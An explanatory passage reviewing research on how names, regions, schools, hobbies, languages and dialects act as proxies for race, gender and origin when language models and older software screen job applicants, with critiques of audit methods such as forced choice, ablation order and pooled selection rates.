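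### City, province and country of origin

A place on a résumé reveals different things depending on whether the person was born there, lives there now or worked there for two years. Someone who went to school in Lagos is probably Nigerian, while someone who once managed an office there could be from anywhere. A foreign country can indicate national origin, a protected characteristic under American law. A region within a country is often associated with wealth or class, and sometimes with ethnicity. In China, for example, growing up in Tibet suggests Tibetan ethnicity.

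In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to choose between two candidates who were identical except for their Chinese province or region. The models made nine kinds of choice, covering education, work and personal relationships. The researchers compared every pair of the country's 34 provincial-level regions, presenting the candidates in both orders.

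The models strongly preferred some regions to others, and their preferences were similar. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another lost every one. For work decisions, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the regions was 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings' average correlation with the size of the regional economy was 0.76. Candidates from richer regions tended to do better in the other tasks too.

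But the models had to choose one candidate, and the candidates differed only in region. A model with a faint preference for Shanghai could pick the Shanghai candidate every time. The results therefore show how consistent the preferences are but not how strong, and an extra year of experience might outweigh them. An employer who uses a model to choose between similar applicants would have more reason to worry than one who uses it to reject clearly unqualified ones.

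The same experiment also asked the models to rate people from each region on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. Claude Sonnet 5 differentiated least between regions in these ratings but was among the models that differentiated most when choosing between candidates. A model's stated opinion of a group may therefore be a poor predictor of its decisions. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored ten mostly older models on 100 neutral questions that forced a choice. Its bias scores ranged from 9.5 for GPT-3.5 down to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a low score on neutral questions may not mean low bias in hiring.

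A location can also affect answers that have nothing to do with it. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) told five models which country the user was in, then made requests unrelated to geography. Without a location, the models hardly ever mentioned that country. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 16.0% of its answers when a short user profile above the request named the country, and in 3.8% when the country appeared only in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). When asked for a metaphor about time, Qwen3-8B told a user in Kiribati that time was a tide there. When the location field contained the word "Unknown", some answers treated it as the name of a place. Col and Chan did not test résumés, but an address line could plausibly affect a model's summary of an applicant in the same way.

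### Schools as cues

Historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) are American institutions founded before 1964 mainly to educate Black students, whom many other colleges refused to admit. Most of their students are still Black, so a degree from Howard University is a strong cue that a résumé belongs to a Black applicant. A résumé without an HBCU reveals little about race, because most Black students go to other colleges. A bachelor's degree from a women's college such as Smith or Wellesley is even stronger evidence of gender, and one from Spelman College in Atlanta, which is both an HBCU and a women's college, signals both race and gender. In other countries, such as Britain and India, the secondary school may reveal more about gender than the college does, because many single-sex schools have "Girls" or "Boys" in their names.

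A foreign university suggests national origin, though how strongly depends on who studies there. A first degree from the University of Lagos points to Nigeria, but one from Edinburgh could belong to a student from almost any country. American public universities often have a region in their names, such as Eastern Michigan University, and they recruit heavily from their own state. Reyes's degree from California State University, Los Angeles, therefore gives some evidence of where Reyes has lived, as an address would.

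Schools are harder to classify than names because they are also credentials, and a degree is meant to teach relevant skills. Replacing Howard with Harvard on a résumé removes a cue to race, but it also changes how selective the applicant's college was, what it taught and how well employers know it. A higher score could result from any of these changes. Prestige is also an imperfect measure of ability because family income affects who can attend a famous college, so a preference for selective colleges may work partly as a proxy for income.

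Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out real schools. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) counts an applicant's level of education as a qualification and their name and home state as proxies, and its résumés list only fictional institutions. This makes the analysis cleaner, but it cannot show how a model responds to the name of a real school, such as Howard.

### Amazon, Upstart and Earnest

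The best-known example of software that learned to penalise a type of college is an Amazon hiring program that predates today's language models. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had spent several years building the program to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It learned from résumés the company had received over a decade, most of them from men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, and also marked down graduates of two women's colleges, which Reuters did not name.

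Amazon's engineers corrected the program's treatment of these terms but could not rule out that it would use others in the same way, and the company eventually disbanded the team. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but people who had worked on it told Reuters that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, attribute the bias to the male-dominated hiring data. The program did not need to be told which applicants were women because it could infer this from the colleges and clubs they listed.

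Companies have deliberately used schools in lending decisions. Upstart, an American company whose software assesses personal loan applicants, considers their education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes for invented borrowers who differed only in their college. *Educational Redlining*, its report, found that a Howard graduate would have paid about $3,500 more than a New York University graduate over a five-year, $30,000 loan. A test with so few profiles can show that the software used the school, but not how Black applicants fared on average.

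Upstart argued that its approach widened access to credit. Results the CFPB published in 2019 showed its model approving 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. But the two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison could not show whether Upstart's model needed to consider applicants' schools to get these results. In late 2020, the company and its critics agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine the model. The review ended in 2024 without agreement on whether Upstart should adopt a less discriminatory but somewhat less accurate alternative.

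Lenders can also replace a school's name with a statistic about it. One such statistic is the cohort default rate, the percentage of a school's former students who default on their federal loans within about three years of starting to repay them. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that had used this rate in its lending model. Her office alleged that the rate disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the practice was illegal.

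Earnest had a better argument than Amazon would have had, since a lender has an obvious interest in anything that predicts default. But a school's default rate describes other people who went there. An applicant with a good salary and no missed payments is still judged by their record, much as a reliable borrower in a redlined area was judged by the neighbourhood's reputation.

### Schools in model-based job matching

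Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, tested whether language models also respond to schools. They took 400 pairs of real job descriptions and résumés from 40 occupations and made 80 versions of each pair by changing the applicant's name and college. The colleges were Ivy League schools, HBCUs, women's colleges and lesser-known institutions. Twelve models scored how well each résumé matched the job, from 1 to 10. The newest were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so the results describe an older generation of models.

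The college affected scores in more occupations than race or gender did. With Llama 3.1, it made a detectable difference in about 40% of occupations, up from 20% with the previous version. But the average effects were tiny. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, replacing an Ivy League college with an HBCU or a women's college changed the average score by at most 0.04 points in any group of occupations, though larger effects in individual occupations could cancel out in these averages. The first Llama model had much stronger preferences and gave HBCU graduates up to 0.46 points more than Ivy League graduates. But it was barely better than chance at telling suitable résumés from unsuitable ones, so its preferences are weak evidence about models that can tell them apart.

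Using the Ivy League as the baseline also mixes race with prestige. If a model scored North Carolina A&T below Harvard, it might score Eastern Michigan just as far below. Comparing the HBCUs with the lesser-known colleges would come closer to isolating race, although those colleges differ in reputation too.

The apparent difference between schools and names may come partly from the quality of the cues. The colleges were real and correctly labelled, but Iso and colleagues generated the names with software, and the lists contain obvious mistakes, such as Lucía and Juana among the Mexican men and Eugenio and Rodrigo among the women. The names representing Black applicants were Zulu and Ghanaian, which a model may associate with Africa more than with Black Americans. Such errors would tend to hide any effect of gender or race.

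## What still reveals a person's group when the name is removed?

Employers who anonymise applications typically leave in details like Marisol Reyes's Spanish, softball and folklórico dancing. These details are harder to remove than a name, and some may help the applicant.

### Measuring recoverability

Researchers can measure how much the remaining text reveals by having a program guess each applicant's group and checking the guesses. The program can be a language model, which relies on what it learned in training, or a classifier trained on résumés labelled with each applicant's group and tested on new ones. A classifier can detect patterns that no human reader would notice. For example, Leininger and colleagues found that word choice still revealed gender in anonymised German résumés written by language models, though it revealed little about ethnicity. But a classifier may also learn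 quirks of one set of documents, and a low score from either kind of program doesn't rule out that another program could guess correctly.

The usual score is called F1. Take 100 résumés, 25 of them from Malay applicants, and suppose that the program labels 30 as Malay and is right about 20 of those. Its *precision*, the share of its Malay labels that are right, is 20/30, or 0.67. Its *recall*, the share of the Malay applicants whom it finds, is 20/25, or 0.80. F1 combines the two:

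F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73.

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one. Accuracy can mislead when groups differ in size. In a pool of 95 White and 5 Black applicants, a program that answers "White" every time is 95% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.49.

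When a résumé is invented, the correct answer is the group the researcher had in mind. A high F1 score then means that the program matches pastimes to groups, such as Malay men, in the same way the researcher did. Real people's pastimes are more mixed, so their groups would usually be harder to guess.

### Languages, hobbies and clubs in Singapore

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind on sociocultural markers. The researchers collected 100 job descriptions from Singapore, covering 20 occupations, and left out any that required a particular language or ethnicity. For each job, a language model wrote one neutral résumé with small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience. The researchers then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Five versions represented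 each combination of gender (male or female) and group (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian). With the neutral originals, this made 4,100 résumés.

Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypes as a stress test. One of the Malay men, for example, speaks English and Malay, practises the martial art silat, helps with crowd control at Friday prayers and follows mixed martial arts. One of the Chinese women speaks English and Mandarin, was a patrol leader in the Girl Guides, visits an elderly day-care centre and bakes pastries.

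The models inferred both ethnicity and gender accurately, with macro-F1 ranging from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The prompt told each model to act as a classifier of Singaporean demography and to make its best guess from stereotypes, so these scores show what the models can infer on request. A model screening applicants might not make the same inference unprompted. A group of 32 volunteers, most of them Chinese, did about as well when they saw the full résumés, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender. They also judged 88.8% of the résumés realistic.

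To find out which markers mattered, the researchers ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes ingredients one at a time. They removed hobbies first, then volunteering, then activities and finally languages. These are the scores for Gemini 3 Flash, with the shortest résumés at the top:

| Markers left in the résumé | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
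| Languages, activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

The macro-F1 of 0.130 is close to the 0.10 that guessing the same ethnicity every time would give with four equal groups. Adding the languages line raises the score almost to the maximum. That line doesn't indicate gender, so the model has to infer it from the netball team, the custom-built computers and the baking.

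Tan and colleagues conclude that language cues drive the inference of ethnicity. Their table shows that languages are enough on their own, but not that the other markers reveal little, because languages stayed in the résumé until the last step. No version mentioned silat and the mosque without also mentioning Malay. When either of two cues is enough to reveal ethnicity, the inference fails only after both are removed, so the result depends on which is removed last. An employer reading this ablation might delete the languages field and believe that the problem was solved, although the other markers could still reveal ethnicity.

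### The same test without the languages

For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, Australia, and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. Every version had the same line declaring professional proficiency in English and no other language. The versions differed only in a passage about community involvement, activities and interests. In one version of each résumé, this passage had no markers of background. In the others, it suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background at one of three levels of salience: explicit, community-based or subtle.

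Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then guessed the applicant's background or answered that they could not tell. On average, they named the intended group 75.7% of the time. Every model was right every time when the cues were explicit, but accuracy with the subtlest cues ranged from 8.6% for the weakest model to 69.0% for the strongest. Random guessing among five groups would be right 20% of the time, but a model can score lower if it often declines to guess or defaults to one group.

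The other markers, at least when reasonably salient, therefore reveal ethnicity even without listed languages. They are also harder to delete than a languages field because they are spread through ordinary sentences. The experiment also shows why auditors should include faint cues, since testing only the explicit ones would have suggested that the nine models were equally good at guessing. All nine were fairly small, with 8 to 36 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and the leading commercial models might infer more from the faint cues.

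### Do these markers change hiring decisions?

Tan and colleagues also had 18 models evaluate the applicants, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the first test, a model compared each résumé with the neutral original for the same job, which had no section on languages and interests. It could choose either candidate or declare a tie, and it saw each pair in both orders. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so a model that ignored the added section would average 0.5. The averages by ethnicity were as follows:

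| Type of occupation | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 0.592 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.556 |
| Mostly female | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Neutral | 0.648 | 0.608 | 0.593 | 0.580 |

Every group did better than the neutral résumé, so models tended to reward the extra section whatever it contained. The differences between groups were smaller, at most about 0.07, but the groups ranked in much the same order in all three types of occupation. Of the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender, Chinese men ranked highest, with an average position of 1.32 across the models. The models agreed about who should come first, but an average rank doesn't show how strongly they preferred Chinese men.

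In the second test, the models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100. Tan and colleagues counted how often each group had at least one résumé with the top score for a job. If the added section made no difference, all 41 résumés for a job would tie, and every group would reach the top score for every job. On average, a group reached it for only about 30% of the jobs, and the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, and Malay women ranked last.

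A résumé can lose its place at the top by a single point, so this measure magnifies small differences. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, all eight groups' average scores were within 1%, or less than one point, of the model's overall average. Differences that small would matter mainly to an employer who interviews only the top few of many similar applicants.

Tan and colleagues repeated both tests, this time asking the models for a rationale of two or three sentences before each verdict. The average gap between the best and worst groups rose from 0.065 to 0.072 in the comparisons, and from 6.3 to 7.2 percentage points in the scoring test. But the gap widened for only 9 of the 18 models in the first test and 10 in the second, about what chance would produce. Asking for a rationale therefore did not reliably narrow the gap, but this is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that asking for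 explanations may amplify bias.

Some of the markers could also be relevant to the job. A robotics club, which appears among the Chinese and Indian men's activities, might reasonably impress someone hiring an engineer. The researchers therefore repeated the comparisons with four models, using résumés that differed from the neutral original only in the languages line. The Chinese version won most often with all four models, although most Chinese versions listed two languages and the Caucasian ones listed three. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.008 for Mistral Small to 0.133 for GPT-5 mini. Languages could still be relevant to the job, however. None of the job descriptions asked for Mandarin, but about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, and a recruiter there might think it useful with customers.

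### The forced-choice artefact

Chen and Xiao suspected that the results of audits like this one depend partly on the question the models have to answer. In 41,717 comparisons, they varied whether a model could declare a tie. When ties were forbidden, models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. The models also preferred résumés with the extra section to those without it, as in Singapore. A passage that pointed to no group won 64.8% of its comparisons, compared with 58.8% to 63.4% for passages that suggested a background.

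When models had to choose between minority and Anglo applicants, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 for employers. The apparent disadvantage vanished when Chen and Xiao allowed ties, and seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

A weak preference can produce such a ratio when a model may not declare ties. For example, a model might rate two candidates equal in 94 of 100 comparisons and have a slight preference in the other six. If it may declare ties, and each tie gives both candidates half a point, the Anglo applicants might finish with 51.3 points and the others with 48.7, a ratio of 0.95. If it must always pick a winner, and settles the 94 ties with the same slight leaning, the Anglo applicants might win 72 times and the others 28 times, a ratio of 0.39, even though the model's underlying preference is the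 same.

The scores showed a similar pattern. Chen and Xiao compared minority applicants directly with Anglo ones and put any shared effect of ethnicity below 0.13 points out of 100. With whole-number scores, an effect of that size would mean about one résumé in eight losing a single point. When they asked for a yes-or-no shortlisting decision, most of the models advanced everyone.

### Why the two studies disagree

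Tan and colleagues' prompt told the models to declare a tie between equally suitable candidates, so forced choice does not account for the Singapore results. Part of the disagreement comes from what the two studies measure. Tan and colleagues emphasise rankings and top-score rates, which can show a clear order among groups whose average scores are almost the same, while Chen and Xiao emphasise the gap between average scores. When Chen and Xiao calculated top-score rates themselves, the margins of error were very wide and the order of the groups changed from model to model. They used 20 base résumés, whereas Tan and colleagues used 100 and found moderate to strong agreement among their models.

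The applicants also differed in how well they met the job requirements. The Sydney résumés met all of the essential requirements and 80 to 90% of the desirable ones, so we would expect most models to shortlist everyone, as they did. The Singapore applicants each fell a little short of the requirements, so a minor detail was more likely to affect the result. And because Chen and Xiao held the declared language constant, their experiment can't show whether listing Mandarin on a résumé helps an applicant more than listing Tamil. In Singapore, that difference alone changed GPT-5 mini's choices.

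The two experiments suggest that current models can often infer ethnicity from an anonymised résumé, but that the markers usually change its score very little. The markers are most likely to affect the outcome when an employer has to choose among nearly equal candidates, or when the languages themselves differ. Neither experiment settles what happens in ordinary hiring.

### Dialect

Applicants mostly write their résumés in the standard language, but they may use a dialect in a chat interview or a social media post, which some screening services also analyse. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) examines how language models respond to African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. The researchers adapted the matched guise, a sociolinguistic method in which listeners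 hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave the models texts that did not mention race, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence beginning "I am so happy".

The researchers paired 2,019 tweets with translations into standard American English, so any difference in the model's response to the two versions had to come from the dialect. They also used unpaired tweets in each dialect, because people who speak differently often discuss different things too. They put each text in a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and measured the probability that the model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word.

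The models associated African American English with words like "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These associations most resembled the earliest results from surveys of Americans' stereotypes that go back to 1933. When the researchers asked the same models about African Americans directly, the answers were much more favourable, and those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were entirely favourable. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. When sentencing murderers, they chose death for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

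These results are dated, since the newest model tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4. They still matter because they showed that training a model to describe a group favourably need not change how it treats members of that group identified only by indirect cues. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. GPT-3.5 described African Americans more favourably, but its associations with the dialect had not clearly improved.

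A small replication suggests that the problem persists in some newer models. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, gave three models 15 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in African American English and one in standard English, and asked whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "janitor" for 14 of the African American English sentences and 8 of the standard English ones. Llama 3.2 chose it for 3 and 1 respectively, and Phi-4 Mini for 2 of each. When asked to name the writers, Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested Deshawn, Jamal and Tyrone only for the African American English sentences, so it evidently connected the dialect with race.

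Fifteen pairs is a very small sample, and some pairs differ in more than dialect. For example, one writer is "exhausted" while the other is "tired as hell". The choice of jobs was also forced. When the researchers asked whether the writer was likely to get into trouble, the models' answer was nearly always no for both dialects.

The training data may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major data sets, partly because quality filters remove it. It also cites evidence that reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, often give higher scores to White mainstream English.

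### Regional speech in Germany

More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect. A dialect can reveal where someone comes from as clearly as an address does, and German employers have sometimes held it against applicants. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with versions in standard German. Ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, then answered questions about the two writers in each pair.

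In one task, the model had to match two job seekers, one of whom wrote in dialect, with two stalls at a careers fair, such as one hiring psychiatrists and one hiring farmworkers. The bias score was 1 if the model always sent the dialect writer to the job needing less education, 0 if it did so half the time and −1 if it never did. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, so it made the stereotypical choice more than 95% of the time. Larger models were generally more biased than smaller ones in the same family.

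To test whether models simply mistake dialect for bad spelling, the researchers corrupted about half the words in the standard German texts with typing errors and misplaced words. Most models still associated the dialect texts more strongly with traits such as carelessness and lack of education than they did the corrupted ones. Hofmann and colleagues had ruled out a similar explanation for African American English. The models in the German study also placed dialect speakers in the countryside, but that association isn't a prejudice, because dialects are more common there.

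As in the forced comparisons in Australia, one of the two writers had to get the worse job, so a score near 1 doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference. Comparing writers side by side may also increase the bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports larger gaps between African American and standard English when models judged two tweets together than when they judged each alone. An employer who has a model rank applicants against each other may therefore get more dialect bias than one who has it score them separately.

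Both of these studies also found that naming the dialect made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found that naming the race made the models' answers more favorable. Bui and colleagues say that developers have focused on racism and sexism and largely overlooked dialect. If so, a model may have learned to avoid bias when a prompt says "African American" but not when it says "writes in Bavarian dialect".

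### Indian and British interviews

Speakers of the same standard language can also differ in how they build sentences and tell stories. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded job seekers in India and Britain answering typical interview questions. They transcribed the recordings with software and replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both 2024 models, then rated 99 Indian and 95 British transcripts on five-point scales. Both models rated the Indian job seekers lower on hireability, overall impression and storytelling. Median ratings were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian job seekers and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the British ones.

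The researchers then used a regression to compare transcripts with similar vocabulary, sentence length, readability and expressions of confidence. GPT-4o and Gemini still rated the British transcripts higher, by 0.44 points for hireability and 0.83 for storytelling. Rao and colleagues suspect that the models favour Western ways of speaking.

That is possible, but the two groups were poorly matched. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 from one university. The British participants were native English speakers, and about half were 30 or older, so many could probably draw on more work experience, which usually helps when describing something like a difficult project. The transcription software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents. To separate the effect of style from the quality of the answers, a study would have to compare the same answer written in both styles,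 as the dialect researchers did with tweets.

In a controlled test, Rao and colleagues gave 50 of the Indian transcripts eight names each, varying gender, caste and whether the name was North or South Indian, and had GPT-4o rate them again. Caste and region had no detectable effect. Gender had a small effect on two of the four ratings that disappeared in a stricter test. This is modest evidence that caste names don't matter, because the test used only 50 transcripts and one older model, which may not have recognised the caste behind every name.

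### Applicants who remove the cues themselves

Some applicants conceal their background before anyone anonymises their résumé. Sonia Kang and three colleagues called this "résumé whitening" in a 2016 paper that described how Black and Asian job seekers change their names or leave out ethnic organisations. To test whether it works, they sent invented résumés to 1,600 entry-level jobs advertised in the United States, according to Quartz's *Minorities in the US who whiten job resumes get more interviews*.

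JBHE's *Study Shows “Resumé Whitening” Increases Chance of Employers Contacting Job Applicants* (2016) reports that employers responded to 10% of Black applicants' unaltered résumés. The rate was 13% when only the name was changed and an African American organisation stayed on the résumé, and 25.5% when both were changed. Most of the increase therefore came only after the second cue was removed too. This fits a possibility the Singapore ablation left open, that a cue can look unimportant when another one gives the same information. The three-point difference from changing only the name could easily be chance, because the 1,600 jobs were divided among two ethnic groups and several versions of the résumé.

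Job seekers whitened their résumés less often when an advertisement said that the employer valued diversity. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Even diversity friendly employers discriminate against racial minority job seekers* reports that these employers were no fairer than others. Applicants who trusted the advertisement and left their résumés unaltered therefore exposed themselves to discrimination that others had avoided. An applicant who whitens a résumé by deleting the presidency of a Black students' association also deletes evidence of leadership experience.

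## How can an audit tell a proxy from a qualification?

An auditor can't tell from selection rates what caused a gap, and may miss the gap depending on which applications they count together.

### What selection rates hide

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics had designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The program then recommended the applicants who played more like the employees. It was not a language model and did not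 read résumés.

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, which passes the four-fifths rule. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants in those positions as often as the most successful group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

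The pooled figures look better because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 50 White applicants for warehouse jobs, and 50 Black and 70 White applicants for finance jobs. Each group then has 120 recommendations from 200 applications, so the pooled rates are equal. In finance alone, the rate for Black applicants is 71% of the rate for White applicants, which fails the rule. Pooling can also create a gap that exists in no single job, if one group applies more often for jobs with low selection rates.

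When an audit checks each position separately, some will fail by chance. Bommasani and colleagues tested 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, and 17.6% failed, or 10.6% after a statistical correction for the number of tests. They had to leave out many other positions because only about 40% of applicants had stated their race.

When many employers rely on one vendor, the same applicants can be passed over repeatedly. Of the people in the data who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than chance would produce if each position's decisions were independent. The researchers found no such excess in the earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which 108 large firms mostly made their own decisions or used different software.

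None of this explains why the software recommended some groups less often. The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each program. Some feature of an applicant's play may have acted as a proxy or measured a skill that the job requires. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no independent measure of the applicants' ability or of how well the scores predicted performance. They say in their summary for Stanford HAI that these tools increase racial bias, but the data do not show whom the same employers would have chosen without the tools.

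### Varying cues in every combination

An experiment can give better evidence of cause. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés from a public data set, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated a salary for each version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert trained in fairness.

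The male version received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. The method is still useful, but these are older models, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

The male and female versions differed in how they described the applicant as well as in the name. One résumé, for example, described "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while its male version described "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". The name, the description or both could have led to the higher salary.

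A *factorial* experiment separates such cues by testing them in every combination. Keita and colleagues ran one on 300 of the résumés with four of the models, using White and Black versions. They treated the name, honorific and pronouns as one cue, the name line, and the gendered descriptions as another. Besides the original male and female versions, they made one with a male name line and female-coded descriptions, and one with a female name line and male-coded descriptions. These are DeepSeek's average estimates as a recruiter, relative to the original female version:

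| | Female-coded descriptions | Male-coded descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Female name line | $0 | +$431 |
| Male name line | +$797 | +$2,050 |

Changing the name line adds $797 when the descriptions are female-coded and $1,619 when they are male-coded, an average of $1,208. Changing the descriptions adds $431 when the name line is female and $1,253 when it is male, an average of $842. The two averages add up to the full gap of $2,050, so the name line accounts for 59% of it.

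Averaging is necessary because the effect of one cue may depend on the other. An auditor who changed only the name line would have reported an effect of $797 or $1,619, depending on which version they started from, though with only 300 résumés that difference could be chance. The Singapore ablation had a similar problem with the order in which the researchers removed the markers.

The other models divided the gap differently. These are the average effects when the models acted as recruiters:

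| Model | Name line | Descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +$1,208 | +$842 | +$2,050 |
| Llama | +$1,171 | +$2,059 | +$3,230 |
| Mistral | +$911 | +$1,904 | +$2,815 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −$329 | +$824 | +$495 |

The negative figure for GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance. The descriptions may therefore explain that model's whole gap, and an auditor who called the gap a bias against women's names would probably have been wrong. When the models acted as senior HR experts, male-coded descriptions again raised the estimates of all four. The name line had a detectable effect only on Llama's estimate, which was $1,731 higher when the name was male.

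The experiment shows which words changed the estimates, but not whether the models should have responded to them. A name, honorific or pronoun has no bearing on what someone's work is worth, so the effect of the name line is hard to defend. The effect of the descriptions is more ambiguous, because a technical lead and a people manager do different jobs. The male-coded phrases also included "senior manager" and "board committee chair", which could justify a higher salary for anyone, so the effect may be partly a response to seniority. A language model wrote the phrases, and no human raters checked whether they sound masculine or feminine.

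Comparisons between racial groups have the same weakness. Each group's applications ended with a different statement about affiliations and, for some groups, languages. If a model estimated a higher salary for the Asian version than for the White one, the cause could have been the name, the second language or the professional society. Keita and colleagues did not separate these cues. The differences between groups also varied widely by model. In the recruiter's role, GPT-3.5 produced statistically significant differences in 19 of 30 comparisons, and Llama produced none.

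### Two ways to misread an experiment

Keita and colleagues also asked the models to suggest ten jobs for each applicant. The top five suggestions for the male and female versions of a résumé had few titles in common. This could reflect steering, but language models also often give different answers to the same prompt, so an auditor needs a baseline to avoid mistaking randomness for bias. In a small check on eight résumés, the researchers sent GPT-4o-mini identical prompts twice and measured the overlap between the two answers, meaning the share of all titles in either list that appeared in both. The overlap was 0.517 for identical prompts and 0.527 for prompts that differed in gender, so the difference in gender had no visible effect on it in this check.

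A second mistake is to tell the model which cues to consider instead of changing the text. In one part of the main experiment, the models received the full résumé but had to estimate the salary "based on the name only". This instruction widened the gender gap in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. With GPT-3.5 as the recruiter, the gap rose from $1,130 to $2,297. The instruction may have made the models rely on the name more than usual, so the larger gap doesn't measure the name's effect in ordinary use.

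The number of résumé versions a factorial experiment needs also doubles with each two-setting cue, so two cues require four versions and ten require 1,024. This is one reason to use software to search for the influential cues instead.

### Separating the paths

In a factorial experiment, every résumé gets every name, but among real applicants, men and women also differ on average in education, experience and where they live. An employer whose program scores men higher will want to know how much of the difference comes from qualifications. An analysis of *path-specific effects* is meant to measure this by dividing the effect of a characteristic, such as gender, among the different ways it influences the decision.

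Yu and colleagues developed such an analysis for hiring, along with the PopResume data set to test it on. They treat education and years of experience as qualifications, and name and home state as proxies. The analysis then divides the total effect in two steps:

TE = NDE + NIE

NIE = BIE + RIE

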